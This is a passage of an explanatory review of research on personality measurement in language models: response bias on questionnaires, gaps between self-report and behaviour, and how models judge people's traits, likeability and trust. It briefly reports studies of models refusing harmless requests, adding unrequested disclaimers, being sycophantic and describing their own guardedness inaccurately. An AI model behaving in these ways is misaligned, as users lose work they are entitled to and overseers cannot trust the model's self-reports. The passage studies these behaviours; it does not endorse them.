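Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.8 on the reverse ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its response bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = +1.0. The model has agreed both that it worries and that it stays calm. Its neuroticism is barely above the midpoint, and its answers mostly reflect a tendency to choose high numbers regardless of the item.

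The same equations turn the correlations into shares of variance. If trait and bias are independent and random noise is small, F and R each have a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance. Their covariance is the bias variance minus the trait variance, because the bias moves both averages in the same direction and the trait moves them apart. Writing ρ for the correlation between F and R, the share of the variance due to response bias is

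share = (1 + ρ)/2

Across the five traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. For neuroticism, ρ was +0.68 among the models and −0.82 among people, which gives shares of 84% and 9%.

The 81% to 90% figure is the share of the differences between models that is due to bias, not the share of any one model's answers. It also depends on which models are in the sample. Five of the 56 models gave the same number in reply to every item, and most of those five were very small. Without them, the correlations were between 0.55 and 0.74, and the same formula gives a share of roughly 78% to 87%.

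Reverse items often contain a "not", and models can mishandle negation. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only reverse items without negations, and the correlations hardly changed.

Stronger models have less of this bias, but they still have some. Among the 46 open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, size made little difference. The ten proprietary models, tested in April and May 2026, included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Their response bias was as large as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to say much about how this group varies, so the 81% to 90% figure mainly describes small and medium-sized open models.

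### How the choice of items creates a profile

On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, the score is the trait plus the bias (θ + b), so the two cannot be separated. Meyer and colleagues define response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. A test is fully orthogonal when half of its items are reverse-keyed.

If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, then the usual score, after reversing the answers to those items, is

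score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

When p = 0.5, the bias cancels out. The table applies this to the model above (trait level 3.2, bias +1.0) on five ten-item questionnaires, all intended to measure neuroticism.

| Forward items | Reverse items | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.2 |

A researcher could make this model look anxious or calm, even by accident, through the choice of items. Comparing traits within one questionnaire has the same problem if the mix of items differs between traits, as it does in the fifty-item IPIP questionnaire.

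The usual checks don't catch this. Psychologists judge a questionnaire partly by its internal consistency, which is how strongly answers to its items go together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between them,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, and psychologists usually regard anything above 0.7 as adequate. But a response bias makes forward-keyed items correlate just as a trait does.

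Suppose the ten items reflect only bias, five of them are reverse-keyed, and items with the same keying correlate at 0.6. Flipping the answers to the reverse-keyed items makes items with opposite keying correlate at −0.6. There are 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so the average correlation is (20 × 0.6 − 25 × 0.6)/45, or about −0.07, and the apparent consistency disappears.

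Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality scales, giving 29 measures with different proportions of reversed items. On those with almost no reversed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 for the models, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced measures, the average correlation was near zero and alpha fell as low as −0.52. The correlation between the proportion of reversed items and consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. Many earlier papers offered a high alpha as evidence that models have stable traits, but it may mean only that the test lacked reversed items.

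Some of the 24 measures were choices between gambles. A model that always picks option B looks like a risk-taker if B is always the riskier gamble, so behavioural tasks need balancing too. Across the measures that had both kinds of item, the models' response bias averaged 0.51 for risk and 0.30 for personality. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more about personality tests than about risk questionnaires.

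The cause of the bias is still unclear. If it came from a tendency to agree with users, most models should lean towards agreement, but some lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Noise is also an unlikely explanation, because a model's bias is fairly steady within one type of test. Meyer and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether the bias begins in pre-training.

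### Can both findings be right?

Salecha and colleagues attribute models' questionnaire scores to a wish to look good, or something that resembles one. Meyer and colleagues attribute them to a preference for one end of the scale. These explanations compete as general accounts of how a model answers questionnaires, but Salecha and colleagues measured a shift that models share, whereas Meyer and colleagues measured how models differ.

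Three invented models show how both can hold at once. The trait is agreeableness and the midpoint is 3.

| Model | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait level | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |

All three models describe themselves as agreeable, a full point above the midpoint, and social desirability bias could account for that entire point. Because every model shares this shift, it adds nothing to the variance between them. All the differences between the models come from response bias, and their forward and reverse averages correlate perfectly. Meyer and colleagues point out that a tendency to give flattering answers would appear in their analysis as part of the trait, because it raises agreement with flattering statements and lowers agreement with unflattering ones.

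The models in the table score well above the midpoint, but the 56 real models clustered near it. If models generally try to look good, the 56 should have scored higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism.

The way the questions were asked may explain this. In their main analysis, Meyer and colleagues put each item in a fresh conversation, which gives a model fewer clues that it is taking a personality test. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores were also close to the midpoint, 0.27 points away on average, when it was given one item at a time, and moved further away as items were added. Neither team tested this explanation, which is inferred from two experiments with different models. The many small models in the larger sample could also have pulled the results towards the midpoint, because a model whose answers don't depend on the items' content will score near 3 on any balanced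 test.

Meyer and colleagues repeated their tests with earlier items left in view. The link between reversed items and consistency remained, so response bias still seems to drive the differences between models in that setting. But consistency across models depends only on how the models differ, so this check can't show whether all the models shifted toward more flattering answers.

The decomposition also helps explain why GPT-4's shift fell from 1.15 to 0.54 standard deviations when every item was reversed in the earlier experiment. Any change in the model's tendency to agree would affect the two versions in opposite directions, so averaging them should cancel it. The average is about 0.85, which suggests that most of GPT-4's shift was social desirability bias and a smaller part was a growing tendency to agree. This rough calculation assumes that the reversed items measure the traits equally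 well, but many of them contained negations, which could also have weakened the effect.

A good questionnaire for models therefore needs to guard against both response bias and flattering self-description. Reversing half the items removes response bias from the score but not the flattery. Presenting statements in pairs matched for desirability removes much of the flattery, but a model can still favour the left or right side. Okada and colleagues partly dealt with this by randomising the side on which each statement appeared.

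### Measuring a role and measuring a default

Some researchers dispute that personality tests fail on models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a test framework, applied to 18 models, as the first to be scientifically validated. The research team, led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, found that larger instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o imitated human traits most accurately. According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, prompts could also shape those traits precisely and change how a model carried out certain tasks.

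Meyer and colleagues list this work among the results that need checking against the keying of the items. Reliability figures from unbalanced tests may well be too high. Response bias is a much weaker objection to the results about shaping, because a preference for high numbers wouldn't make a model's answers follow a description it had been given. The forced-choice experiment supports this, since the models' answers to ordinary rating scales tracked the traits of their assigned personas well.

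The disagreement shrinks once we separate answers given in an assigned role from answers given without one. A capable model told to be a shy, careful person can work out what such a person would tick. Meyer and colleagues assigned no role, so their models had to answer items such as "I like to go to parties" about themselves. A model has no obvious truth to report there, so its answer may depend more on the format. A questionnaire can therefore be a fair measure of how well a model plays a role but reveal little about the model when it has none.

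In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) go further and doubt that the default has a personality at all. They compared models' test answers with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. Meyer and colleagues leave the question open. A test written for people may miss dispositions that models have, and one way to check is to write a test about things models do.

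### Self-description and behaviour

The most direct way to check a model's self-description is to compare it with the model's behaviour. In September 2025, researchers compared models' answers to Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires with their behaviour on tasks involving risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. Research on humans suggests which direction many of these links should run. Agreeable people, for instance, tend to go along with others. In small and medium-sized models, the links ran in the expected direction about half the time, no better than chance. Larger models did better only sporadically.

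Instruction tuning and preference training made the models' trait scores steadier and the correlations between traits more like those in people. In people, agreeableness and conscientiousness tend to rise together as neuroticism falls. That combination also makes a good impression, so a growing social desirability bias could produce the same pattern. The more coherent profile therefore isn't strong evidence that a personality has formed.

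The researchers also gave models an agreeable persona and tried to detect it from their answers. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had been given the persona by at least 36, while the same rise in sycophantic behaviour multiplied them by at most 1.4. A self-control persona likewise changed what models reported about themselves but had no reliable effect on their risk-taking.

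This seems to contradict the Cambridge finding that shaping a model's traits changes how it does certain tasks. The difference may be due to the tasks. Writing like an agreeable person is close to describing oneself as one, while accepting a user's wrong answer is a different behaviour that alignment training has already heavily influenced. None of these tests used reasoning models.

All of this work used questionnaires designed for humans, so the gap might exist only because human traits describe chatbots poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30 times each and always in a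 fresh conversation.

Contreras based the structure of the test on the models' answers. He looked for groups of items on which the same models scored high, and kept the 100 items that clearly fitted one of five groups. The resulting scales were highly internally consistent (alpha of 0.93 or above) and distinct from the Big Five.

To measure behaviour, he wrote 20 ordinary user requests that could prompt the relevant behaviour but did not require it, and collected 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

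| Scale | What a high score means | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts, gives structure, engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

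The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09. People and LLM judges agreed with each other much more, so the models' replies did differ in ways an observer could see. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

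Imprecise human ratings explain only some of this. Unreliable ratings limit how strongly even a perfect self-description can correlate with them. For guardedness, that limit was about 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. For verbosity, the correlation reached 71% of its limit. However, self-described verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12), so it may track noticeable padding more than length.

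With only 25 models, the results for individual scales are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average across the five scales is more certain, and its interval has an upper limit of 0.18, which makes a moderate overall link unlikely, at least for these 20 requests.

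Contreras concludes that the gap between scores and behaviour comes from self-description itself, since he had removed the human vocabulary. But he kept the five-point agreement scale, and the results from Meyer and colleagues suggest another explanation. If models differ on such scales largely in which end they favour, their scores would fail to predict behaviour even if the items suited them well. The boldness and verbosity scales are especially vulnerable to this bias because they have few reversed items. Across the new questionnaire, however, forward and reverse items differed by at most 0.22 points within a scale, so response bias probably isn't the full explanation.

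Models' scores clearly depend in some way on the format of the items. Contreras also wrote items that described a situation and offered four courses of action, similar to the situational judgement tests in some combined batteries. Models that scored high on a quality in the direct statements were no more likely to score high on it in the situations (average correlation −0.07). Comparing a forced-choice version of the questionnaire with the same behaviour would help show how much of the gap comes from the rating scale.

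On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. The difference remained after Contreras allowed for the length and formatting of the replies. It comes from a single comparison that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), so it may not replicate. If it does, the models' self-descriptions and the LLM judges' ratings reflect some idea of a good assistant that people don't share, and a developer who validated the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it was accurate.

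## How well do models judge other people's personalities?

Researchers can compare a model's rating of someone's personality with a questionnaire that the person fills in. The model may rank people in the wrong order, for example by rating a careless person as more conscientious than a careful one, or it may rate people too high or too low on average.

### Ranking and level

The usual measure of ordering is the correlation r between the model's ratings x and people's own scores y:

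r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It equals 1 when the ratings rise exactly in step with the scores and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Bias is the difference between the averages, x̄ − ȳ. The correlation depends only on distances from each average, so adding a point to every rating changes the bias and leaves r as it was. In this invented example, two judges rate the conscientiousness of five people from 1 to 5.

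| Person | Own score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Carla | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| David | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Eva | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Judge A has a perfect correlation but a bias of a full point, so A is the better judge for an employer choosing between Ana and Eva. Judge B is better for someone who only wants the group's average, because B has no bias, even though its correlation is zero.

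Many studies report the mean absolute error, the average size of a judge's errors regardless of direction. This measure combines the two problems into one number. It is 1.0 for Judge A and 0.8 for Judge B. A third judge who knew nothing about anyone and gave everybody a 3 would have the lowest error, 0.6.

People's own scores can be wrong too, and those who know them well agree with them only moderately. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026) cites correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 between people's reports of their own psychological symptoms and reports by others. The models in that study reached 0.42. Personality traits differ from symptoms, but a correlation of about 0.4 is respectable for this kind of judgement.

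### Interviews and guided chats

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, got much weaker results. They used interviews in which 518 US adults talked about their recent experiences and emotions. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 predicted how each person had answered a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The correlations for single items ranged from −0.18 to 0.27. The highest, for "tends to be lazy", accounts for only about 7% of the differences between people's answers. For "is outgoing, sociable", all three models had negative correlations.

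The ratings weren't random, though. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, added GPT-5 mini and reported how closely three of the models agreed with each other. On whole traits, their agreement was between 0.54 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Their correlations with the speakers' own scores were far lower, all below 0.30. The models seem to share an idea of what a conscientious or anxious person sounds like, but it doesn't match how these speakers described themselves. Asking the models to reason step by step cut their agreement to between 0.11 and 0.34 without consistently improving accuracy.

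On single items, the models avoided the middle of the scale and overused the ends, sometimes the unflattering one. About 400 people rated themselves high on having an active imagination, but GPT-4.1 mini rated fewer than 100 of them high. The models' ratings were more favourable on whole traits. Roughly 100 people's own scores put them in the high band for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the models placed nearly 300 more people there.

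Those trait-level figures may reflect a scoring error. The questionnaire measures openness with two items, one about imagination and a reverse-keyed one about having few artistic interests. If 400 of 518 people claim an active imagination, it is odd that one analysis counts only about 50 people as high on openness. Hundreds of imaginative people would need to have at most a middling interest in art. Averaging the two items without first reversing the second would produce this pattern. It would also pull people's own scores towards the middle, making the models look more flattering than they are.

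The weak correlations may also be due to the material as much as to the models. The researchers removed common words from the transcripts using a standard list that includes "not", so a model could have read "I'm not outgoing" as "outgoing". The questionnaire has only two items per trait, which makes people's own scores noisy. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on the same interviews and scores, and no correlation reached 0.26. This isn't conclusive, because the models had only a few hundred interviews to learn from, but it suggests that the interviews contain little that would predict these scores.

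Models judge personality more accurately from other material, such as streams of thought and daily video diaries. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on both. Their scores matched self-reports at least about as well as other people's ratings usually do, and the average of the seven models matched self-reports best. Accuracy from Facebook activity falls in between. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, the highest correlations for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ranged from 0.18 to 0.31, after averaging over the two models and two years of posts.

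A model can also generate the questions itself. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short chats with each of 33 people. One question was whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A separate model then scored each person from all 20 transcripts, and the researchers compared these scores with the person's scores on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. The last column of the table gives the p-value for the difference between the two methods' average scores, so a small value is evidence of bias.

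| Trait | Correlation | p-value for difference in averages |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.58 | 0.036 |
| Openness | 0.46 | 0.485 |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 0.441 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.084 |
| Agreeableness | 0.38 | 0.002 |

The ranking is most accurate for extraversion, but the scores also show a detectable bias, much like Judge A's. Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods statistically equivalent for the three traits that showed no significant difference. That claim is too strong, because a study of 33 people could easily miss a real difference. The correlations are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from about 0.04 to 0.64.

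Still, these correlations are clearly higher than those from the life-event interviews. The chat questions were designed around the five traits, the model could follow up on vague answers, and the questionnaire was five times as long. Any of these could explain the improvement.

### A game against five opponents

*Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the direction of the errors. Forty-two people recruited at a university played a trust game against five characters run by GPT-4o, each with an extreme level of one Big Five trait. They played six rounds against each character, and in each round the two sides talked and then independently chose to cooperate or defect. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then read the game records and rated the player on each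 trait from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with a 44-item questionnaire that the players had filled in beforehand.

The models overrated conscientiousness and underrated openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. For extraversion, the errors in the two directions roughly balanced. To see how large such a bias is, let O be the part of the mean absolute error that comes from rating people too high and U the part that comes from rating them too low. Then

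mean absolute error = O + U

bias = O − U

With all five records, GPT-5.4's mean absolute error for conscientiousness was 0.555 points, and overrating accounted for more than 80% of it. Overrating therefore contributed at least 0.44 points and underrating at most 0.11, so the average rating was at least a third of a point too high.

The models judged a player's personality more accurately when they saw the player with several opponents. Across the six models, using all the games reduced the average error by between 11% and 22% compared with using the best single opponent. For example, one player scored 3.62 for neuroticism on the questionnaire. The estimate was 1.80 from the game against the agreeable opponent, where the player was relaxed, and 4.30 from the game against the risk-loving extravert, where the player kept saying how anxious they were. The estimate from all five games was 3.80.

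The variety of opponents helped, not just the amount of text the models had to read. With six rounds spread over the five opponents, GPT-5.4's average error was 0.636, compared with 0.706 for six rounds against the most informative single opponent.

A simple model shows why this has a limit. Suppose each rating is off by a bias b that is the same in every context, plus an error with variance σ² that is independent from one context to the next. If we average the ratings from n contexts, then

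expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

With b = 0.4 and σ = 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.52 for one context and about 0.23 for five, but it stays above 0.16 however many contexts we add. The models in the game read the five records together instead of averaging five ratings, but the result was similar. Errors shrank in both directions, but the models still mostly overrated conscientiousness and underrated neuroticism.

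Zhang and colleagues recommend calibrating each model separately for each trait. For example, if a model rates conscientiousness a third of a point too high, we can subtract that amount. This would correct the model's average rating but not how it ranks people, and the correction might not carry over to other people or tasks. It also wouldn't show why somebody cooperated, which could be out of kindness, caution or calculation. Even with all the games, GPT-5.4's error was highest for agreeableness, at 0.841. More rounds of the same game won't do much to separate these motives, so a different kind of task is probably needed.

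### Everyone is "high"

A personalised assistant has to infer what a user is like from much less, perhaps a few remarks about holidays and films. To test this, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, built a dataset called PACIFIC. It contains 1,200 preferences in 20 areas of life, each labelled as typical of people high or low in one of the Big Five traits. For example, a preference for routine indicates low openness. People checked 200 of the preferences, along with the questions that accompany them, and agreed with 95% of the labels.

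The researchers tested one small model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. It correctly identified every preference from the high end of each trait. At the low end, it identified none for openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, 5% for agreeableness and 40% for neuroticism. Its overall accuracy was 54.5%. A program that always answered "high" would also get every high-end preference right and score 50% overall, so the model's perfect result at the high end is not evidence that it can judge personality.

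The same model did much better, at 85.7%, when it labelled possible activities instead of users' preferences. It identified more than 91% of the activities that suited people low on agreeableness or neuroticism. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model labels an event as routine or unsociable more readily than it labels a person that way. That may be right, but the two kinds of text also differ in form, since the preferences are often strong statements of dislike and the activities are short neutral phrases.

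According to the paper, the failure leads to bad advice, such as suggesting something new to a user who likes routine. But the paper's own results show that this depends on how the assistant is built. In another test, the model chose which of four suggestions a user would like. Without any information about the user, it was right 25.75% of the time, about the same as chance. With five of the user's preferences on the relevant trait, it was right 63% of the time, and it did better for people at the low end of several traits. It chose correctly for 95% of the questions about users low in conscientiousness, compared with 42.5% for those high in it.

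So the model could use a preference for routine even though it couldn't name the trait behind it. Replacing what users have said with an assistant's own summary of their personality is risky, because this model would describe nearly everyone as open, organised, sociable and kind, and later advice would be based on that description. Adding the dataset's correct trait labels to the preferences raised accuracy to 76%, but labelling the suggestions as well reduced it to 57.25%, and giving only labels, without the preferences, reduced it to 37.75%. Until a system can recognise people at both ends of a trait, it seems safer to keep the user's own words.

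Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, found a related bias in GPT-4 and four small open models. The models read essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts and labelled each trait as present or absent. A longer prompt describing the trait produced more usable answers, but it also made the models more likely to say the trait was present. Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's training, so at least part of this bias comes from the prompt.

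### When the person is also a model

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) had models judge other models instead of people. They gave each of 100 GPT-4o agents a personality and had it talk to 15 observers, also GPT-4o, which played friends, relatives and colleagues. The agents then rated themselves on the fifty-item IPIP questionnaire, and the observers rated them on the same items.

On average, the observers rated an agent 0.91 points more agreeable than it rated itself (d = 1.07). The gap was 0.39 points for conscientiousness (d = 0.46) and at most 0.2 points for the other traits. Among people, the gap between self-ratings and ratings by those close to them is at most d = 0.27 on any trait.

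It isn't obvious whether the observers or the agents are wrong. The observers may be too generous, or an agent told to be unkind may rate itself that way on the questionnaire but stay polite in conversation. In the second case, the observers are describing what they saw. Huang and Hadfi favour the view that the self-ratings are biased, partly because a small group of human raters ranked the agents' agreeableness more like the observers did (rank correlation 0.85) than like the agents themselves (0.63). But a rank correlation, like r for Judge A, doesn't depend on the average level, so it can't show whose ratings are 0.91 points out. Comparing the human raters' average with the other two averages would be a better test.

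Adding observers made the ratings more reliable up to about five to seven observers, with little gain after that. The gap in agreeableness remained even with 15 observers. We should expect this if the same model plays every observer, since they would all share its biases.

### Is alignment training the cause?

Researchers often attribute these errors to alignment training, which they say teaches models to see people favourably. Zhang and colleagues suggest it as one source of the high conscientiousness and low neuroticism ratings, and Zhao and colleagues blame it for the failure to recognise low levels of a trait. Zhu and colleagues consider instruction tuning a likely cause of the inflated ratings in their interviews.

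A favourable view should lower ratings of neuroticism and raise ratings of every other trait. The table compares this prediction with the results for each trait from the game, the interviews and an earlier study of Facebook posts, *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024).

| Trait | Prediction | Game | Interviews | Facebook posts |
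|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Too high | Too low | Fairly close | Too low for GPT-3.5 |
| Conscientiousness | Too high | Too high | Too high | Too low |
| Extraversion | Too high | Balanced | Somewhat high | Too low for GPT-3.5, too high for GPT-4 |
| Agreeableness | Too high | Too low | Too high | Too low |
| Neuroticism | Too low | Too low | Fairly close | Too high |

The prediction holds for two of the five traits in the game. It fits the interviews best, but the possible scoring problem there would exaggerate this pattern. For the Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both judged people too unfavourably on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, although both models had been through alignment training. If alignment training produces a favourable view, other factors can easily outweigh it.

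The PACIFIC results fit the flattery explanation less well than they first appear to. A model that flattered people should readily describe them as low in neuroticism, but Gemma identified only 40% of the preferences that indicate low neuroticism and all of those that indicate high neuroticism. The comparison is imperfect because the dataset treats wanting safety and guarantees as the sign of high neuroticism, which hardly seems like a fault. But a general tendency to answer "high" would explain the results for all five traits without any flattery.

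The low ratings of openness and agreeableness may be due to how little evidence the game provides about either trait. Choosing whether to cooperate or defect gives players little chance to show curiosity or imagination, and their motives for cooperating are unclear. A model may therefore guess near the midpoint, which would be too low for the many people who rate themselves above it on both traits. People may also flatter themselves on the questionnaire, in which case an accurate judge would appear to underrate them.

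None of these studies compared a base model with its aligned version on the same task, so the role of alignment training is still conjecture. Zhang and colleagues propose that comparison, and suspect that pre-training text with too many positive descriptions of people also contributes. Both versions would need to rate the same people, using statements keyed in both directions so that a preference for high numbers isn't mistaken for a good opinion of others. Researchers would also need to report correlation and bias separately, since alignment training could make a model rate people more generously without making it worse at telling them apart.

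## Whom do models like, trust and agree with?

Likeability and trustworthiness are harder to check than personality traits because they depend on how a person seems to others, which the person's own questionnaire can't measure. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models with one another and with people.

### Rating twelve students

Social attraction is how likeable and easy to get along with someone seems, rather than how good-looking they are or how useful they would be as a colleague. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, published in August 2026, studied how models judge it using profiles of 12 invented undergraduates. The researchers built each profile from ten characteristics, such as warmth, handling of conflict, entitlement and aggression. They designed four students to seem socially attractive, four mixed and four unattractive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the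 profiles and the researchers revised them.

Thirty-four models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and other developers rated each student three times, using a questionnaire with five statements and a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the statements were reverse-keyed, which removes four fifths of any tendency to give high numbers. Most models gave nearly the same ratings each time.

All 34 models put the three groups in the intended order, with averages of 6.16, 4.70 and 2.93. They also agreed closely on the order of the individual students. The study measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated. For n profiles, where R̄ is a profile's average rank,

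W = 12 × Σ(R̄ − (n + 1)/2)² / (n³ − n)

W was 0.948, mostly because the chosen profiles fell into three well-separated groups. If the models had agreed only on which group each student belonged to and ordered the four students within each group at random, the average ranks would have been about 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5, with four students at each. The sum of squared deviations from the mean rank would have been 4 × 16 + 4 × 0 + 4 × 16 = 128, giving W = 12 × 128/1,716, or about 0.90. The actual W was higher, so the models also agreed on some distinctions within groups.

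The models also used the scale differently. The most lenient model gave an average rating of 5.09 and the harshest 3.87. Some models spread their ratings more than twice as widely as others. So a student's score depends a good deal on which model does the rating, even if the student's rank does not.

### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

Agreement among thirty-four human judges is reassuring partly because their mistakes are somewhat independent. Language models learn from overlapping text, and some learn from each other's outputs, so they can make the same mistakes.

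A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each rating is the sum of the quality we want to measure, an error that all the models share, and an error specific to one model. Let their variances be 1, 1 and 0.1. Two models' ratings then correlate at

(1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.95

but the correlation of either model's ratings with the quality itself is only

1/√(1 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.69

If the shared error had a variance of 4, the correlation between models would rise to 0.98, but their correlation with the quality would fall to 0.44. Averaging more models removes only the third component. The interviews that Zhu and colleagues used are a real example, because the models agreed with each other far more than with the speakers' own scores.

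The researchers wrote the profiles with a language model's help to contain recognisable signs of warmth or contempt, and the raters recognised them. This shows that the models can read such signs. The study didn't measure anyone's behaviour, so it doesn't tell us whether people would enjoy the company of someone the models like.

### More extreme than people, except about faces

To compare the models with people, the researchers shortened six of the profiles, two from each group, and turned the students into employees of an AI start-up. Half of the 198 participants rated these profiles with the original genders, and half rated them with the genders swapped. Fourteen models rated both versions. The table gives the averages for the swapped version.

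| Group | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 5.57 | 6.23 |
| Mixed | 4.31 | 4.18 |
| Unattractive | 2.79 | 2.22 |

The top and bottom groups were 2.78 points apart for people and 4.01 for models, or 44% more. With the original versions, the models rated the attractive profiles about half a point higher than people did and the unattractive ones about half a point lower. People and models ranked the profiles in much the same order, and their average ratings of the six profiles correlated at 0.98, though here too a high correlation was likely because the profiles fell into three groups. They disagreed most clearly about Theo, an employee with limited warmth who was not always available to others. People liked him better.

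The models rated the unattractive employees lower than people did, so alignment training can't simply have taught them to think well of everyone. One possible reason the models' ratings were more widely spread is that the profiles state people's virtues and faults more plainly than a real introduction would. The human averages may also be too moderate, because careless answers pull them towards the middle. An attention check removed only two participants.

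Models showed nearly the opposite pattern when rating photographs. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compared how 2,513 people and four models (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) rated the attractiveness of 102 faces. The models matched the average human ranking at least as well as individual people did, but they rated the faces higher than people did and avoided both ends of the scale. Models may avoid calling faces ugly but not avoid calling contemptuous behaviour unpleasant, though neither study tested this. Whatever the reason, a correction that works for one kind of rating could make another worse.

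### A weak test for gender bias

The social attraction study found no effect of gender. The models' average rating was 4.22 for the six original profiles and 4.21 for the gender-swapped versions, in which Dominic became Dominique and the pronouns changed to match. People's ratings didn't differ significantly either.

The comparison used only six profiles. More seriously, both sets contained a balance of men and women, so a general preference for one gender would cancel out. Suppose a model rates every woman half a point higher than an identical man. If three of the six original employees are women, the preference adds 0.25 to the average of the original set. After the swap, the other three are women, so it adds 0.25 again and the two averages are equal despite the bias.

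In a separate test that avoids this problem, the researchers gave 14 models the same mixed profile of an employee called Alex Wilson and changed only the pronouns. The average rating was 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and the differences were not significant. So most of the evidence against a general gender preference comes from a single profile. The result is compatible with the gender differences that Sharma and colleagues found in verdicts on quarrels, where the models had to take a side.

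### Whom would a model lend money to?

Trusting someone goes further than liking them because it means accepting a risk that depends on what they do. A standard theory in psychology gives three grounds for trust: competence (they can do the job), benevolence (they wish you well) and integrity (they keep to principles you accept). Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, tested how much each ground affects trust in others by models and by people. They first posted the study in April 2025 and later added newer models, including GPT-5.

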